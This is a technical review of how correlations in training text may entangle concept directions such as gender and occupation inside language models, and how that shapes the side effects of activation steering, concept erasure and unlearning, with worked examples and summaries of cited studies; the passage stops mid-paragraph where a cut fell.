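# Correlated concepts in training data, entangled concept directions, and the side effects of steering, erasure and unlearning

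## Concept directions and the three ways of editing them

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and many concepts, such as gender, sentiment or politeness, correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. Researchers can use these directions to strengthen or weaken a concept in what a model writes, or to remove it from the model's internal representations. They can also train a model further to make it lose a chosen piece of knowledge. These edits often have unintended side effects, which correlations in the training text may explain. For example, nursing appears with women more often than with men, so a model may store the two concepts in overlapping directions, and editing one would then change the other. This explanation requires that correlations in the text produce overlap inside the model, and that the overlap predicts what an edit changes.

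Pushing a model's representation of a person towards "woman" can also change the model's prediction of that person's job. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, showed such changes as text. They turned short biographies into vectors with a text encoder, moved the vectors of men to where the vectors of women lie, and used a second model to turn the results back into prose. In one biography, a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax became "Ms. Wax", and family law appeared among the practice areas. A stronger push made family law the only practice area. In doctors' biographies, "Dr." often became "Ms". Moving women's biographies towards "man" made words such as "developer" and "managers" more frequent. Some of this is noise from the second model, which paraphrases and alters details even when the vector is unedited. Avitan and colleagues corrected their word counts for this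 noise, but they could not completely separate it from the effects of the edit.

The link also appears in models that answer questions. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) gave Qwen-1.8B, a small chat model, a person's first name and industry and asked for the person's job. The model's answers for feminine and masculine names differed most on "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology, and on "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. Removing the gender component from the model's internal state narrowed most of the largest gaps, although the gender direction came from a task that involved only identifying which gender a sentence described.

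But changing the gender does not always change the job. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), researchers inserted internal activity from the word "male" into a model while it wrote a description of a patient with multiple sclerosis. The patient changed from a 42-year-old woman to a 45-year-old man, and little else in the description changed.

### Activations and directions

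A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a vector for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries, so one can picture it as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. Each layer adds its output to what the earlier layers passed on, so a change at one layer travels to all the layers after it.

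According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and how far an activation lies along that direction corresponds to the concept's strength. The idea comes from older work on word vectors. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from that work, in which the step from "queen" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "man". *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of ways to adapt models, lists proposed examples of concepts with such directions, including sentiment, language identity, truthfulness and political ideology.

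*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes a stronger form of the hypothesis, in which concepts that do not logically interfere with each other can be changed independently, and their directions are perpendicular under some way of measuring angles. In that ideal case, editing one concept has no side effects on the others. However, this measure need not be the ordinary one, and two directions that are perpendicular under one measure can overlap under another. The basic hypothesis also has limits, because some concepts occupy several dimensions or trace a curve, though a linear readout can often still detect them.

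The usual way to estimate a concept direction is the difference of means. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used it for 36 behaviours of a chat model. For honesty, one would take a question such as whether the sky is often blue, append "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, and record the activation at the answer in each. Doing this for 250 questions, averaging the activations for each kind of answer and subtracting gives the direction:

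d = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

A linear probe is a classifier fitted to predict the concept from the activation. Its score is the dot product w · h plus a constant, where h is the activation and w is a vector of weights, the probe's readout direction. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this a decoding probe and contrasts it with an encoding probe, which predicts the activation from the concept. For a concept with two balanced values, the difference of means is the simplest encoding probe.

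The directions d and w generally differ. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain why with a distinction from neuroimaging. If a concept moves activations along v, the difference of means recovers v, provided that nothing else differs between the two groups. The best linear probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of the activations, a table of how much they vary in each direction and how those variations are related. Because a probe is fitted only for accuracy, w turns away from directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons, even if the concept also moves activations along them. The two are guaranteed to agree only when the activations vary equally in every direction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) makes the same distinction in vision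 networks, between the direction that carries a concept's signal and the filter that extracts it despite distractors.

Researchers mostly compare directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, so a value of 0.6 is a large overlap.

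### Steering, erasure and unlearning

Steering adds a concept direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the concept. The weights don't change, so the developer can switch the edit off at any time. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, call the steered behaviour the source and each behaviour they measure a target, and count any effect of a source on another behaviour as a side effect. They tested pairs from a list of 67 behaviours in three open models, and steering one behaviour significantly changed the other in 33 to 50 per cent of those pairs.

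Concept erasure transforms the activations so that nobody can predict the concept from them any more, at least with a linear classifier. The typical edit measures how much of the concept an activation contains and subtracts that amount:

h′ = h − (g · h)d

The vector g measures the concept, and d is the direction subtracted, scaled so that g · d = 1. Fel and colleagues prove that the subtraction removes all linearly readable information about the concept only if d is the direction along which the concept moves the activations. Projecting out a probe's direction instead disables that probe, but a new probe can still detect the concept. Even a correct erasure does not guarantee neutral output. When Avitan and colleagues erased gender from women's biographies with LEACE, a method that makes the smallest change sufficient for linear erasure, human annotators took 66 per cent of the resulting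 texts to be about men, against 11 per cent before. The texts also used words such as "classrooms" and "babies" less often.

Unlearning changes the model's weights. Developers assemble a forget set, such as instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, and a retain set, such as ordinary biology. They then train the model to do badly on the forget set without changing how it does on the retain set. The risk is that the model also loses knowledge close to the forget set that the retain set did not protect. Many unlearning methods never compute a concept direction. Overlap between directions could explain the damage these methods cause, but it is not part of the procedure.

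### Three meanings of "entangled"

Researchers use "entangled" for different situations that are easy to confuse. Sometimes they mean that the model represents two concepts along vectors that are not perpendicular. This overlap is a property of the model and does not depend on how well anyone has measured it.

An estimated direction can also mix two concepts that the model represents separately. If the women in a set of examples are mostly nurses and the men mostly engineers, the difference of means for gender will also contain occupation. Estimates are sensitive to less obvious choices too, such as prompt format. Braun and colleagues estimated directions for the same behaviours with seven prompt formats. The resulting vectors steered about equally well, but the cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07, which is nearly perpendicular, to 0.86. This is a reason for some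 caution about relying on a single cosine between two different concepts.

The remaining use is joint change, where an edit aimed at one concept also changes another in the output. Researchers can show this without measuring a direction. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two unrelated traits, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Without further instructions, the trained Qwen3.5-9B model never discouraged friendships. When instructed to talk like a rubber duck, with no mention of friendship, it discouraged them in 45 per cent of its answers. The same instructions had no such effect on a model that had not seen the documents. Co-occurrence in training text can therefore produce joint change, but the experiment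 does not show whether overlapping directions are the reason.

Joint change also differs from a loss of information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compares ways of steering gender in Llama-2-7B, then fits new probes to test how well a person's profession can still be recovered. Adding a vector made words of the intended gender more likely than words of the other gender in 92.6 per cent of cases, and the new probes recovered the profession 56.2 per cent of the time, the same as before steering. A more thorough conversion, which also removed much of the original gender signal, lowered profession recovery by 6.7 points. Even when the profession signal is intact, the model's guesses about jobs may change, because its later layers may process the steered activation differently from a new probe.

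### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between writing and reading. Let the writing direction of gender be (1, 0), with positive values for women, and that of occupation be (0.6, 0.8), with positive values for nurses and negative values for engineers. Both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.6, so the directions overlap heavily.

A male engineer has gender −1 and occupation −1, which puts his activation at

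−1 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, −0.8)

Steering by 2 along gender moves it to (0.4, −0.8), which is exactly the activation of a female engineer, as intended.

Whether steering gender also changes the occupation score depends on how later layers read occupation. If they read it along its own writing direction, the score is 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −1.6 before steering and −0.4 afterwards, a shift of 1.2 towards "nurse". If they read it along (0, 1.25), which recovers occupation exactly, the score is 1.25 × (−0.8) = −1 both before and after. The angle between the two concept directions is the same in both cases, so it does not determine the side effect on its own.

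In general, steering by α along v changes a readout w by α(w · v). What matters is the overlap between the direction someone adds and the direction a later layer reads, and the cosine between two writing directions measures that only if layers happen to read along them. The choice of steering vector matters for the same reason. The readout that recovers gender exactly is (1, −0.75), or (0.8, −0.6) once rescaled to length 1, and steering along it reverses the pattern:

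| Steer by 2 along | Change if occupation's readout is (0.6, 0.8) | Change if occupation's readout is (0, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), gender's writing direction | +1.2 | 0 |
| (0.8, −0.6), gender's readout direction | 0 | −1.5 |

The formula from Fel and colleagues also gives the readout (0, 1.25) when gender and occupation vary independently and by the same amount, without noise. Real activations are noisy, and the two concepts are correlated in real text. Under those conditions, gender provides some evidence about occupation, and the most accurate readout of occupation will generally use it. Correlations in the training data could then affect the output through the readout, even when the concepts' writing directions are perpendicular.

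There are three views of where side effects come from. The first is that models give similar directions to concepts that occur together, and that superposition, in which models store more concepts than they have dimensions, adds to this. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) looks for such a link by measuring how far mentioning a job moves a first name's representation along the gender direction. The second view is that the overlap is mainly in the estimated directions, which pick up any confound that separates the two sets of examples used to estimate them. The third view is that side effects arise in the layers after the edit. This would fit the finding by Ong and colleagues that their best similarity measure explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in what steering changed.

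## First view: models place concepts that occur together close together

On the first view, side effects start with concepts occurring together in the training text. The evidence goes back to word embeddings, which predate today's language models and give each word a single fixed vector. Training sets these vectors using only which words appear near each other, so it is easier to trace how co-occurrence affects their geometry than it is in a large model.

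### Gender and occupation in word embeddings

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional word vectors that the word2vec algorithm had learned from Google News articles. They subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and found that a single direction, which they called the gender direction, explained most of the variation in the differences. When they ordered occupations along the difference between "she" and "he", "homemaker" and "nurse" were at the female end and "maestro" and "skipper" at the male end. This order agreed moderately with crowd workers' ratings of which jobs are stereotypically female or male (a rank correlation of 0.51), and more closely with the order in a second embedding, which a different algorithm had learned from web pages (0.81).

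Most of the overlaps were small, though, and the striking cases were exceptions. Across 327 occupations, the absolute cosine with the gender direction averaged 0.08, compared with about 0.05 expected for random vectors in 300 dimensions.

Removing the gender direction also changed how other words related to each other. Before the edit, the five occupations closest to "softball" as opposed to "football" included "receptionist", "waitress" and "registered nurse". By Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure, gender accounted for 67 per cent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After they removed the gender component from gender-neutral words, these three jobs dropped out of the top five, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" entered it. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted this change, but it resembles a side effect because an edit to gender altered the link between a job and a sport.

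The embedding places "nurse" closer to "woman" than to "man" because it draws on all the contexts that the words share. Counting word pairs would not have predicted this, because writers tend to mention what is unusual, and "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse".

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, derived how large the gender component of a word should be. Let b be the vector from "woman" to "man", scaled to length 1. Then for any word w,

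w · b = c × log( p(w | man) / p(w | woman) )

where p(w | man) is the probability of finding w near "man", and c depends only on the pair of gender words. The formula holds if the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics exactly and if the vector a word has as context is a fixed multiple of its ordinary vector. Under those conditions, a word's position on the gender direction is simply a rescaled ratio of counts.

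Real embeddings have too few dimensions to reproduce the statistics exactly, and the errors are systematic. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the counts implied a gender association of −0.190 for "nurse" (negative means female), but the actual value was −1.047. The average size of the association rose from 0.253 to 0.450 over 68 stereotyped words but barely changed for 200 randomly chosen neutral words. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to words with many neighbours in common moving closer together when dimensions are limited, even if the words seldom appear side by side. "Doctor" is an exception, as its value shrank from −0.135 to −0.059.

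The same reasoning applies to any two words. According to Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, an embedding with enough dimensions satisfies, under simplifying assumptions,

wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ log( Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ) )

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their overall frequencies. Words that co-occur more often than chance get vectors with a positive inner product. With fewer dimensions, the embedding keeps only the strongest patterns in this table of log ratios.

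Months co-occur in a strong pattern, since how often two appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The theory predicts that their vectors form a circle, and they do. Karkada and colleagues then deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because other words are seasonal too. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" and "beach" more with "August". Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order. This suggests that just deleting the sentences that mention both "nurse" and "woman" would not separate the two, because hundreds of other words carry the same association.

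*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry, including one that makes embeddings of musical chords form the circle of fifths.

### Superposition and the older account of overlap

Superposition is the usual reason for thinking that a language model lacks room to keep its concepts apart. Each layer has thousands of dimensions, but if the model represents more concepts than that, their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Work on superposition calls these concepts features.

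Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in small networks that compress a list of feature values f into a shorter vector h and then try to recover the list:

h = Wf
f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The model writes feature i into h along the direction wᵢ, which is column i of the matrix W. The second step uses the same matrix, so the model also reads feature i out along wᵢ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants called biases, one per feature.

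*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) works through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. The network represents the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. If each feature independently appears in 1 per cent of inputs, a ReLU readout recovers about 99 per cent of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers half. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both appear absent.

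The network can fit more features than it has dimensions because the features are sparse, meaning rarely present, and uncorrelated. Elhage and colleagues found that networks spread such features out as evenly as they can, for example placing five features in two dimensions at the corners of a pentagon. The remaining overlap is noise, which they call interference. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias removes small positive amounts. If language models worked this way, chance would largely determine which concepts end up close together, and steering "woman" would be no more likely to disturb "nurse" than to disturb an unrelated concept.

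Much of the later work keeps this picture. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still treats positive overlap as harmful interference. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the connections that superposition creates between features a central issue for understanding a whole model rather than just its behaviour on one example.

But features in text are correlated, and Elhage and colleagues also studied that case. Their networks kept correlated features perpendicular if there was room. With less room, they placed the features as close together as possible, and with still less they merged a pair into a single direction that no longer distinguished the two. So the 2022 work already included a version of the first view, but only for networks short of space.

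### When overlap helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that overlap between correlated features is often useful, not just tolerable. They used the same kind of network, an autoencoder, on real text. Each sample was a list of ones and zeros recording which of 10,000 frequent words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The network had to compress this list and then reconstruct it. Because the features are words, the researchers knew exactly what the network was storing and along which direction. Nobody knows this for a language model.

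Substituting the first step of the network into the second gives the reconstruction of word i:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the signal from word i itself. The sum is the interference from the other words in the sample, each of which contributes in proportion to its inner product with word i. If those words tend to occur with word i, their contributions are evidence that word i is present too.

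The clearest case is an autoencoder without the ReLU. The best such network with m dimensions keeps the m principal components of the data, the directions along which the samples vary most. If the data vary along no more than m directions, reconstruction is perfect and the interference equals

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

which is exactly the part of the signal that the word's own term leaves out. For example, suppose that two words always appear together and the network has one dimension. It can give both words the vector 1/√2, or about 0.71. When the words appear, each gets half of its reconstructed value from itself and half from the other. The price is that if only one of them ever did appear, the network would read both as half present.

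Sharing directions also keeps the weights small. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If a network gives each of 10,000 words its own direction of length 1 and filters out the noise, that sum is about 10,000. If a 200-dimensional network keeps the principal components instead, the sum is 200, or one per dimension. Weight decay therefore pushes a network towards shared directions, and so does a tight bottleneck, meaning few dimensions for many words.

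Prieto and colleagues first showed the effect of the bottleneck with twelve artificial months, generated so that neighbouring months tend to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle, as principal components would. With six to ten, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in the older account. With twelve, it gave each month its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

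On the Wikipedia text, a 200-dimensional network grouped words by meaning, with separate clusters for sports and for proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned with weight decay. The real months formed a circle in a 1,000-dimensional network, with words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. A linear readout recovered 98 per cent of the variance of the months, so the network did not need the ReLU to tell them apart, even though no two of their directions were perpendicular.

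The word "Christmas" shows the two mechanisms working together. Given "Christmas" alone, the network reconstructed it at only 0.2 instead of 1. In real samples that contained the word, context improved the reconstruction 81 per cent of the time, and "December" was one of the words that helped. When "December" appears without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal for "Christmas". If all twelve months appear, their contributions nearly cancel because the months point in different directions around the circle.

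Rarer words depend on context even more. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when the word appeared alone, but recovered more than half of its variance in context. Even words it reconstructed badly were in the right semantic cluster. A rare word's direction may therefore consist mostly of what it shares with its neighbours. If so, steering it would amount to steering the whole topic.

### From overlap to side effects

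In this network, side effects follow directly from the formula. Steering adds δwⱼ to h, which changes the score of every other word i, before the ReLU, by

δ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

Strengthening "December" therefore raises the score for "Christmas", and weakening it lowers that score. The side effects fall on correlated concepts and follow the sign of the overlap. They are also symmetric, because strengthening "Christmas" by δ raises "December" as much as strengthening "December" by δ raises "Christmas". If we instead steer by α along a unit vector, the score for concept i changes by α‖wᵢ‖ times the cosine between that vector and wᵢ, so the cosine correctly ranks the side effects among concepts whose vectors have similar lengths.

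A changed score changes the output only in some contexts. In an article about chemistry, the negative bias may cancel the whole effect, but in one about winter holidays, the score for "Christmas" may already be so near the threshold that a small change could affect the output.

By the same arithmetic, erasure should seriously damage only close neighbours. Projecting out wⱼ multiplies word i's own signal by 1 − cos², where cos is the cosine between the two words' directions. Word i loses 36 per cent of that signal at a cosine of 0.6 and 1 per cent at a cosine of 0.1.

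This is the strongest form of the first view, because a single quantity, the inner product, follows from the data and determines the side effects. It also fits a control experiment by Ong and colleagues. Steering along random directions changed behaviour scores by only about 0.007, compared with roughly 0.2 for a typical significant side effect. The gap would probably be smaller if overlap were evenly spread noise.

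### Whether the argument carries over to language models

The clusters weakened as dimensions were added, so they may be weak in a language model if its layers have enough dimensions for their concepts. This is hard to tell because nobody knows how many concepts share a layer. Prieto and colleagues found that even in an 800-dimensional autoencoder, a linear readout was enough for only the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

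Elhage and colleagues' results are even less favourable to the first view. When they trained a larger network on two groups of correlated features, the features within each group were nearly perpendicular, which would protect the concepts that, on the first view, an edit should disturb. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. In the 2022 experiments with correlated pairs, every principal component carried a lot of variance, so a network could not save space by dropping any. Variation in real text is concentrated in fewer components, but this concentration increases as each sample covers more text. Twenty lines or paragraphs is a long sample, although the clusters also appeared with ten in a different collection of web text.

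A more serious problem is that the autoencoder reads and writes with the same weights. Some language models share weights between their first and last steps, but the layers in between, where researchers usually steer, have separate weights for reading and writing. Correlations can still cause side effects when the weights are separate. A linear autoencoder's best overall map from input to output stays the same, so writing "December" still raises "Christmas" by the same amount, but the angle between the two writing directions no longer has to reflect this. Karkada and colleagues make the corresponding point about embeddings with separate word and context vectors. Stretching and skewing all the word vectors leaves every prediction unchanged if the context vectors are adjusted to compensate. The data therefore determine the products of reading and writing vectors, but not the angles among the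 writing vectors.

Experiments with separate reading and writing weights give mixed evidence. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) studied a small network with 100 input features and found that the learned reading weights were almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the writing weights, the matrix that best undoes them. Because the writing directions overlapped little, this was close to reading each feature along its own writing direction, as in the autoencoder. The two methods differ more as overlap grows. In the two-dimensional example with gender and occupation, the pseudoinverse gives the readout (0, 1.25), which removes the side effect entirely despite a cosine of 0.6. With more concepts than dimensions, a readout can do this for some pairs but not for all of them.

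*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) tests the assumption in sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activations down into many features, with only a few active at once. When the autoencoders had separate weights for reading and writing features, pairs of writing directions shifted towards positive alignment, but the reading weights limited how much one feature affected another's score. So two features can lie close together without interfering much with each other.

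The autoencoder also reconstructs words it has already seen instead of predicting new ones as a language model does. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. However, they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, and it used the same weights for its input and output words.

Two studies found evidence in an actual language model, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle of months in its activations. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder to extract about 16,000 features from one of its layers and recorded which ones were active in the same 256-token blocks of text. Features that were active together also tended to have similar directions. The match between groups based on shared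 activity and groups based on direction was 954 standard deviations above chance, which rules out coincidence but is little guide to how strong the relationship is for a particular pair. The groups were also very broad, such as code and mathematics versus English prose, so the result doesn't show an overlap between specific concepts like "nurse" and "woman".

Some overlaps have causes other than correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict which of two American cities lies further north, south, east or west, using data in which no cities were correlated. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because coordinates are useful for the task. A language model might likewise place two concepts close together because it uses them in similar computations.

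Finally, the autoencoder's directions are the columns of its weight matrix, but researchers have to estimate a language model's directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that confounds can contaminate these estimates.

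## Second view: the overlap lies in how directions are measured

On the second view, much of the overlap between estimated directions comes from the examples researchers use to estimate them, even if the model represents the concepts separately. A short calculation shows how large this effect can be.

### How correlated examples produce overlap

Suppose a model writes gender along w₁ and occupation along w₂, two perpendicular vectors of length 1. Let a be 1 for women and −1 for men, and let b be 1 for nurses and −1 for engineers. The activation for a person is then

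h = a w₁ + b w₂ + noise

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with either concept. The researcher's examples include as many women as men and as many nurses as engineers, but a and b have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0.5, three quarters of the women are nurses and three quarters of the men are engineers.

Among the women, a is always 1 and b averages ρ, so their average activation is w₁ + ρw₂. Among the men it is −w₁ − ρw₂. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference of means for gender, and the same calculation gives the one for occupation:

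δ₁ = 2(w₁ + ρw₂)
δ₂ = 2(w₂ + ρw₁)

Leaving out the factor of 2, the two vectors have a dot product of 2ρ and each has a squared length of 1 + ρ². Their cosine is therefore

cos(δ₁, δ₂) = 2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

| Correlation ρ | Share of women who are nurses | Cosine between the two estimates | Cosine between the gender estimate and w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.55 | 0.29 |
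| 0.5 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.98 | 0.62 |

A moderate correlation is enough to make two perpendicular concepts look almost identical. Collecting more examples of the same kind does not help, because the apparent overlap is not sampling error. The assumption behind the calculation is also natural for language models. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) points out that the part of an activation that carries a concept and the part that does not both depend on the preceding text, so their values are correlated even if the model stores them separately.

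Overlap that comes from measurement still causes side effects. At ρ = 0.5, steering with δ₁ adds half a unit of occupation for every unit of gender, whereas a cleaner vector would add none. This side effect grows with the cosine between the two estimates, so finding that cosines predict side effects would not by itself favour the first view over the second.

The model's own directions may overlap as well. If their cosine is c, the measured cosine is (m + c)/(1 + mc), where m = 2ρ/(1 + ρ²). A measured cosine of 0.8 could come from perpendicular directions and a correlation of 0.5, from a true cosine of 0.8 and uncorrelated examples, or from a mix of the two, such as a true cosine of 0.53 and a correlation of 0.25.

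A researcher who has labels for both concepts can undo the mixing, because δ₁ − ρδ₂ is proportional to w₁. Comparing female nurses only with male nurses also undoes it. Both methods work even if w₁ and w₂ overlap.

Without occupation labels, one can multiply δ₁ by the inverse of the activations' covariance, Σ⁻¹. If there is no noise, Σw₁ = w₁ + ρw₂, so Σ⁻¹ turns the mixed vector back into w₁. There are two catches. Noise makes the correction incomplete: if it has variance s in every direction, the result is proportional to

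(1 + s − ρ²) w₁ + ρs w₂

With ρ = 0.5 and s = 1, the vector still contains 0.29 units of occupation per unit of gender, down from 0.5. Another problem is that multiplying by Σ⁻¹ produces a readout direction, which matches the writing direction here only because w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular. In the earlier example, where the writing directions had a cosine of 0.6, the multiplication would produce gender's readout direction, and steering along that direction can also change occupation.

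### Planting a topic in the examples

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested the effect of skewed examples directly. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark with concepts such as words related to fishing and phrases about dog training, and sorted the instructions in the data into five topics. They then built two equal-sized sets of examples, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single topic.

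The baseline vector was the average activation for the target concept minus the average over all concepts. With the skewed examples, this vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic, so the topic accounted for about 72 per cent of its squared length. Its steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the vector from the natural mix. Using topic labels to subtract the topic component raised the score to 0.583, which suggests that the topic caused the lower score.

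Contrastive Covariance Steering, the method that Xenos and colleagues propose, does nearly as well without topic labels. It does need examples of other concepts, which they call classes. The method first averages the activations in each class, and then averages those class means to get a common centre, μ_G. The uncorrected vector for a target class t is

δ_t = μ_t − μ_G

Next, it computes a scatter matrix S_c for every class c. For any direction, this matrix gives the average squared distance of the class's examples from the centre along that direction. The method subtracts the average scatter of the other classes from that of the target:

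A_t = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other classes)

The number r sets how heavily scatter in the other classes counts against a direction. The k leading eigenvectors of A_t are the perpendicular directions that best satisfy this criterion, with large scatter for the target and little for the other classes. The last step keeps only the part of δ_t that lies within these k directions. If P_t is the matrix that projects onto them, the steering vector is

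v_t = P_t δ_t

Suppose δ_t contains 3 units of the concept and 4 units of a topic, so its cosine with the topic is 0.8. Suppose also that the other classes have a scatter of 10 along the topic and none along the concept, and ignore the spread among the target's own examples. If we keep one direction, its cosine with the topic falls to 0.66 at r = 1 and to 0.13 at r = 10. The method suppresses the topic because the topic also varies in the other classes.

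In the planted-topic test, the projection reduced the cosine with the topic from 0.849 to 0.071. The steering score was 0.543, 88 per cent of the method's score with the natural mix. The score combines ratings of how strongly the concept appears, how fluent the text is and whether it is relevant to the instruction. These ratings show that contaminated vectors steer worse, but they do not measure how often the planted topic appeared in the output.

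Ordinary examples seem to contain confounds too. Even when no topic was planted, adding the projection to the usual difference of means raised AxBench scores by 0.28 to 0.36 points in three language models. Contrasting the target with just five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit. Scores peaked with 20 and fell with 50, perhaps because a larger pool includes concepts related to the target, so the projection removes part of the target as well.

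Some methods for cleaning up vectors don't address this problem. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, kept only the sparse-autoencoder features that differed most between examples with and without the concept. This can remove random variation, but a planted topic would remain because it also differs between the two sets. The best of four settings improved difference-of-means steering in Llama-3.1-8B for five of six behaviours, by 4 to 10 percentage points, or two to five of the 50 test prompts per behaviour.

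### Concept activation vectors in image models

Researchers ran into the same problem earlier in image recognition, where a concept direction is called a concept activation vector. They usually use the weights of a linear probe as the vector. For "striped", the probe would separate images with stripes from images without them.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied how these vectors respond to correlated concepts. They generated three sets of images of simple shapes and trained a network on each. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive overlap. When only triangles could be red, the vectors had a small positive overlap. When red and triangle always occurred together, the cosine between their vectors was nearly as high as the cosine between repeated estimates of the same concept's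 vector. The vectors for mutually exclusive colours often had negative cosines with each other, so the vector for "red" partly represented "not blue" and "not green".

Such overlap can give a false impression of which concepts a network uses. Nicolson and colleagues studied how networks recognised striped triangles, for which colour is irrelevant. They measured how often a small step along a concept's vector raised the network's score for this class. When only triangles could be red, "red" came out as important, along with "striped" and "triangle". Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use colour.

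This conclusion is uncertain. Every red shape in those images was a triangle, so a network could use redness as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. The three networks were also trained on different images, so their internal representations may have differed as well as the estimates.

An experiment on skin lesions avoids the second problem because it changed only the examples, not the network. Nicolson and colleagues computed vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. The classifiers used to compute the vectors were 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the negative examples were random images, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate when they were images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. The researchers found that the choice of negative examples can substantially change what a vector means.

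Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried to separate correlated vectors without retraining the network. They began with vectors equivalent to differences of means and adjusted all of them together to minimise

L = L_CAV + α L_orth

The first term is small if each vector still fits the activations for its own concept. The second adds up the squared cosines between the vectors for different concepts, so it is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. The method was tested on 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities, and on artificial birds in which each type of beak came with a particular type of tail 70 per cent of the time. In both cases the vectors became almost perpendicular and still distinguished images with a concept from images without it nearly as well as before. If α was too large, they became much worse at this.

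The separated vectors also had fewer side effects. In an image generator, adding the original vector for "wearing necktie" also added moustaches and glasses, while the separated vector added a necktie and changed the rest of the image much less. These were selected examples, but Erogullari and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They put a timestamp on 40 per cent of the photographs of blonde people and 0.5 per cent of the others, so that a network would learn to treat timestamps as a sign of blonde hair. They also added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without one.

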